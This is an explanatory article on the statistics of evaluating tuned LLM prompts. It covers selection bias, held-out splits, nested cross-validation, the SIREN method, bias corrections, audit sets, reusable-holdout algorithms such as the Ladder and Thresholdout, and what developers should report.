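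Fox and colleagues used GEPA to improve the judges' prompts. In the main experiment, GEPA rewrote the prompts using 45 consultations and selected which rewrites to keep using 20 others. The researchers had set aside another 47 consultations before the search began and used them only for the final test.

The new prompt for one judge, which checks the note for each fact in turn, gained 5.2 points on the 20 selection consultations but lost 2.3 points on the 47 held-out ones (95% interval −7.4 to 2.7). The new prompt for the other judge, which reads the whole note at once, passed an acceptance rule fixed in advance. Its held-out gain was 0.4 points, while single runs of the baseline varied by about 6 points.

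A significance test on the selection data alone would have shown that the 5.2-point gain was weak evidence. The gain came from 8 improvements and 3 losses, and two equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time.

Error rates from small sets are just as unreliable. A prompt from an earlier search mistakenly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes (9%) in one test and 22% in a larger one. The first figure has a 95% interval from about 3% to 28%, so the two results don't conflict.

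(The failed searches don't show that no prompt could help. They ran the judge without any reasoning step. One prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts before checking them, and its held-out score rose from 0.546 to 0.669 when Fox and colleagues gave the model room to reason.)

*More Debate, Same Evidence* provides a more extreme example, the tie on 24 development items mentioned in the first section. Each tied version beat the original prompts by one item, so both searches produced the same measured gain. On held-out items, one version scored 5.8 points higher than the original prompts and the other scored 2.5 points lower. With 24 items, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 6.5 points even if they disagree on only 10% of the items.

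### How a split can fail

A random split by item isn't enough when several items share a source. The note pairs in the clinical study came in groups from the same consultation, so Fox and colleagues kept each consultation in one part of the split. Otherwise, the optimizer could have learned facts about a patient who also appeared in the final test. Shared sources also reduce the amount of evidence. The 131 incomplete notes in the held-out set came from only 47 consultations, so treating the notes as independent would make the standard error too small. Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations to compute their intervals.

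Near-duplicates cause the same problem and are easy to miss. Hu and Tang separated their items by identifier, but found after the experiment that 12 TREC questions in the held-out set also appeared word for word among the remaining items. Of the 144 main TREC runs, 58 included at least one of these questions in the data used for the search. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, so it could change a score by at most a third of a point. Removing the 12 questions did not change the conclusions. The overlap could be much larger in a benchmark built from templates.

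Checking a held-out split repeatedly also makes its results less reliable. *More Debate, Same Evidence* compared seven alternative prompts with the original on its 120 held-out items. The best alternative fixed seven answers and broke none, which gives a p-value of 0.016 for a single comparison but about 0.11 after correction for all seven. The study then compared that prompt with the original on a second set of 120 items, where it gained 5.0 points. The second result is better evidence because those items weren't used to choose the prompt.

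A random split cannot show what happens when the kind of task changes. Fox and colleagues applied the judges' cutoffs from their benchmark to 261 real notes from commercial products, and none of the cutoffs carried over. The ranking of the judges held up better. After recalibration, the prompt that told the judge to list the facts first still found more omissions than the best of the simpler judges, with half as many false alarms. A developer who expects the task to change should hold out a whole source, such as a later month, a new customer or another product, instead of a random sample of the same data.

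### Nested cross-validation

A developer with 100 labelled items can't set 310 aside. Cross-validation lets each item serve for tuning at one time and for testing at another. In the nested version, the tuning takes place inside each split:

1. Divide the items into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and run the entire search on the other four, including any further split that the search needs for selection.
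3. Score the returned prompt and the seed on the part that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other parts and average the results.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) shows why the outer loop matters. Varma and Simon generated datasets in which the two classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They then tuned support vector machine classifiers by ordinary cross-validation. On 38% of the datasets, the estimated error of the tuned classifier was below 30%. Nested cross-validation removed most of this bias. Cawley and Talbot used the same remedy in the comparison of 13 datasets described earlier.

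Because the search can return a different prompt in each split, nested cross-validation estimates $\theta(B)$, the average accuracy of the tune-then-deploy procedure, for a search on 80 items. Fang and colleagues argue that nested cross-validation helps less with prompts, because the model's weights stay fixed and a given prompt produces the same answers in every split. That is true of a single prompt, but it does not ensure that the search returns the same prompt each time.

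If there are 100 items and the returned prompts are about 70% accurate, a single 50/50 split tests on 50 items and has a standard error of 6.5 points. Five-fold cross-validation tests on all 100, which reduces the standard error to roughly 4.6 points, and it gives each search 80 items instead of 50. It requires five searches, plus a sixth if the developer then tunes on all 100 items to get a prompt for deployment, which leaves no items to test that final prompt.

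If the list of prompts is fixed, repeating the split takes almost no extra compute. The developer scores every prompt on every item once, then reuses those scores for each split, choosing a prompt on one half of the items and evaluating it on the other. This requires a list that doesn't depend on those items. If an optimizer wrote the prompts in response to all the items, the prompts already reflect both halves, and splitting the items afterward can't remove that influence.

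### SIREN step by step

SIREN, by Zhang and colleagues, is a repeated-split method with confidence intervals. It runs after the search ends and requires a pool of items that the optimizer did not use.

1. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ candidates from the search.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights.
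4. Apply the weights to the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten splits and average the results.
6. Compute a confidence interval with a multiplier bootstrap.

Step 3 uses soft selection. The top candidate does not get all the weight, but a higher score brings a higher weight. If candidate $k$ scores $\hat S_k$ on the scoring half and $\hat T_k$ on the held-out half, the result for one split is

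$$\hat Y=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\hat T_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{\hat S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\hat S_j/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. When $\tau$ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the top candidate.

The bootstrap estimates how much the final average would vary with a different pool of items. It first computes how much each item contributed to the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through its effect on the weights. It then subtracts the average contribution from each item's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the results. Repeating this step 2,000 times gives a distribution that determines the interval, without rerunning the model or the search. Using the same random draws for several systems also accounts for their being tested on the same items.

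The statistical guarantees depend on soft selection. When two candidates are nearly tied, changing one item can switch the winner, which makes the estimate jump under hard selection. In a simulation with near-ties, intervals based on hard selection contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft selection. The guarantees apply to a fixed shortlist, so they don't account for the possibility that a new search would produce a different one.

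### What the MMLU-Pro results show

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for 11 open models with random search and with DSPy, at four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. The table gives each estimate's average distance, in percentage points, from the study's reference value.

| Subject and optimizer | Winner's score on the whole pool | Repeated splits, hard selection | SIREN |
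|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, while SIREN's result almost exactly matched it. This does not clearly show that SIREN is better, because the reference is SIREN's own soft rule, averaged over 100,000 random splits of the same stored scores. SIREN averages ten such splits, so the two should be close whether or not the rule measures something useful.

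The differences for the other methods also mix error with a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau=1$ for scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. If one candidate scores 40% and nine others score 30%, the best one gets only 11% of the weight, and the soft rule gives 31.1%. A developer who deploys the best candidate would get 40%, if that score holds up. The reference is thus close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a good winner should be above it.

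The hard selection column helps separate the two. Hard selection also chooses on one half of the items and scores on the other, but it always takes the top candidate. Its results are free of the winner's curse, yet they were up to 2.25 points above the reference. Reusing the items can account for only the remaining 0.7 to 0.9 points of the winner's excess, and some of that may arise because choosing on half the items produces slightly worse winners.

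Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. In 165 of 176 cases, both methods correctly indicated whether tuning helped. The winner's curse was small here, probably because the pool was used only to choose from a finished shortlist and not to guide the search.

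The choice of target can still change a decision. In a test that used DSPy to tune prompts for Yi-1.5 on mathematics, with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the default prompt scored 19.6%. SIREN's estimate for the tuned version was 19.3%, so tuning appears useless. Repeated splits with hard selection gave 21.1%, which suggests that the best prompt on the shortlist was better than the default. A developer who deploys one top-scoring prompt needs the hard-selection estimate. SIREN is more useful for comparing systems or search budgets with valid intervals, preferably with a temperature that matches how the developer will choose.

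### Corrections that need no new items

Some methods try to correct the winner's score with nothing but the data that produced it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compared six ways to report a winner:

- leave the score as it is
- choose on one part of the development items and score on the rest
- subtract a bound on the bias for $K$ independent candidates
- subtract the same kind of bound for the effective number of candidates
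- use cross-fitting, which chooses on one part, scores on another, then swaps the parts and averages
- estimate the bias with a bootstrap, as in the leaderboard study described earlier

It compared them on bias, mean squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the true accuracy. Correcting with the effective number beat correcting with the raw number on all three, and no other method had a lower mean squared error. Correcting with the raw number was worse than leaving the score uncorrected.

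The earlier example of 50 prompts shows why correcting for the raw number of prompts fails. The winner's score is only about 3.3 points too high, because the prompts' errors are correlated. The usual bound for 50 independent candidates is $3.2\times\sqrt{2\ln 50}$, or about 9 points, so subtracting it makes the developer's estimate almost 6 points too low. Part of the excess comes from ignoring the correlation, and part from the square-root approximation. The exact $\kappa_{50}$ gives a correction of 7.3 points, which is still 4 points too large.

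Even a correct effective number, about four in this example, gives a poor result in the wrong formula. The exact $\kappa_4$ gives the right correction of 3.3 points, while the square-root formula gives 5.4. This difference might also help to explain the preprint's surprisingly low effective numbers. For a bias of 8.8 points and a standard error of 5, the square-root formula gives about five independent candidates, while the exact one gives 16. A developer who infers an effective number from one formula should use the same formula to calculate the correction.

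The effective number is also hard to estimate in practice. One of the preprint's two estimates uses the gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy, which a developer without new items doesn't know. The other needs only the table of right and wrong answers but, as explained earlier, doesn't measure selection bias reliably. The preprint's ranking of the methods is therefore encouraging for correlated pools on its three classification tasks, but it doesn't provide a method that works without held-out data.

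### A small audit set

Hu and Tang used the 20-round rewriting programs described earlier to compare a correction that needs no new items with an audit that needs a few. The correction shrinks each accepted rewrite's lead over the other rewrites in its round, using the program's estimate of how much of that lead is real. The audit scores the seed and the current instruction on items that the program never used for selection.

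The table shows the typical error of the reported gain (the root mean square error) in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra model runs | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Report after shrinking | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
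| Audit with 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the program reported scores that were on average 10.8 points too high. An audit on 64 unused items removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 model runs, a tenth of the program's limit for scoring candidates.

Shrinking also removed nearly all of the average bias, but only because errors in different settings canceled. For greedy programs, the corrected gain was up to 8.5 points too low in some settings and up to 5.8 points too high in others. Shrinking overcorrected on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and undercorrected on the other tasks.

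The last column shows that, with 256 selection items, the program's own report had a lower typical error than an audit with 64 or even 128 items. An unbiased estimate can still be far off when it comes from few items. But the report was 1.8 points too high on average, which matters when readers combine many studies, because averaging reduces random errors but not the bias.

An error of 5.7 points is also nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in the programs with 16 selection items. The errors in the table imply a $v_\Delta$ of about 0.17 to 0.24, which is this large because twenty rounds of rewriting change many answers. By the formula above, detecting a 5-point gain would then take roughly 530 to 740 items. A 64-item audit therefore has too few items to confirm a small improvement, though it can expose a grossly inflated claim.

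### When people must query a held-out set repeatedly

A competition site has to test each participant more than once, and a team that works on one product for years will want to check its held-out scores more than once. Two algorithms limit how much each check reveals about the held-out data.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed for competitions, shows only the best score so far. In terms of accuracy, it works as follows:

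1. Choose a step $\eta$, such as 5 points.
2. Score each new submission on the held-out set.
3. If it beats the displayed best score by more than $\eta$, round its score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display that.
4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

This defeats the majority-vote attack described earlier. The attack needs the exact score of every random guess, but nearly all of them would get the same reply. With a suitable step, Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ submissions on $n$ items, the displayed score is with high probability within about

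$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the best true accuracy so far, up to a constant. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, even if participants adapt every submission to the replies. A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step, because it sets the required improvement from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best.

The guarantee is weak for small sets. With a step of 5 points, the displayed score can rise at most 20 times, so 100 submissions can produce at most $101^{20}$ different sequences of replies. Counting outcomes as in the earlier section then gives a 95% confidence bound on the error of about 22 points with 1,000 items and 2.2 points with 100,000, before adding the step itself. The step also hides real improvements of a few points, which are often the only ones left for a prompt search to find.

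Thresholdout, from *The reusable holdout* (2015) by Dwork and colleagues, returns a score for every query but consults the held-out set sparingly. It uses a threshold $T$ and a budget $b$:

1. Compute the prompt's score on the selection set and on the held-out set.
2. Compare the gap between them with $T$ plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the selection score.
4. If it is larger, return the held-out score plus a little random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
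5. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

The prompt from the first section scored 71% on the selection set and 66% on held-out items. With a threshold of 4 points, the developer would probably get a reply near 66%. For a prompt that scored 68% and 67%, the reply would probably be 68%, and the developer would learn only that the two scores roughly agree.

Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers to $m$ adaptive queries stay within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with high probability if the held-out set has on the order of

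$$\frac{\sqrt{b}\,\log m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items, apart from further logarithmic factors. What uses up the held-out set is therefore mainly the number of times the search has overfitted, not the number of questions.

At the set sizes people use for prompts, chance alone would use up the budget. If both sets have 200 items and a prompt is 70% accurate, the gap between its two scores has a standard deviation of 4.6 points even without overfitting. Well over a third of queries without overfitting would exceed a threshold of 4 points. With a threshold high enough to prevent this, the algorithm would miss most of the inflation that matters.

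This may be why the main prompt optimizers use neither algorithm. OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA all use exact scores on their selection sets. Kaggle's competitions relied on private test items instead. Hu and Tang cite both lines of work but tested different acceptance rules inside a search. For a team with a few hundred items, a simpler policy is to keep several small held-out sets, use each for one decision and then move it into the selection set.

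### What to report

A reader can judge a tuned score if the developer gives five things:

- **Candidates tried:** the full count, including prompts tried by hand and abandoned runs.
- **Set sizes:** the number of items in the training pool, selection set and held-out set, how the developer divided them, and how often anyone looked at the held-out scores.
- **Both scores:** the seed's and the winner's results on the selection set and on the held-out set.
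- **Standard errors:** above all that of the held-out gain, computed from the item-by-item differences and by group where items share a source.
- **Seeds:** the number of separate searches with different random seeds, with the result of each one and not just the best.

The example in the first section could be reported in three sentences: "We scored 40 candidates on 200 selection items, where accuracy rose from 62% to 71%. On 870 held-out items, which we used once, accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, a gain with a standard error of 1.1 points. Two more searches with other random seeds gained 2 and 4 points on the same held-out items."
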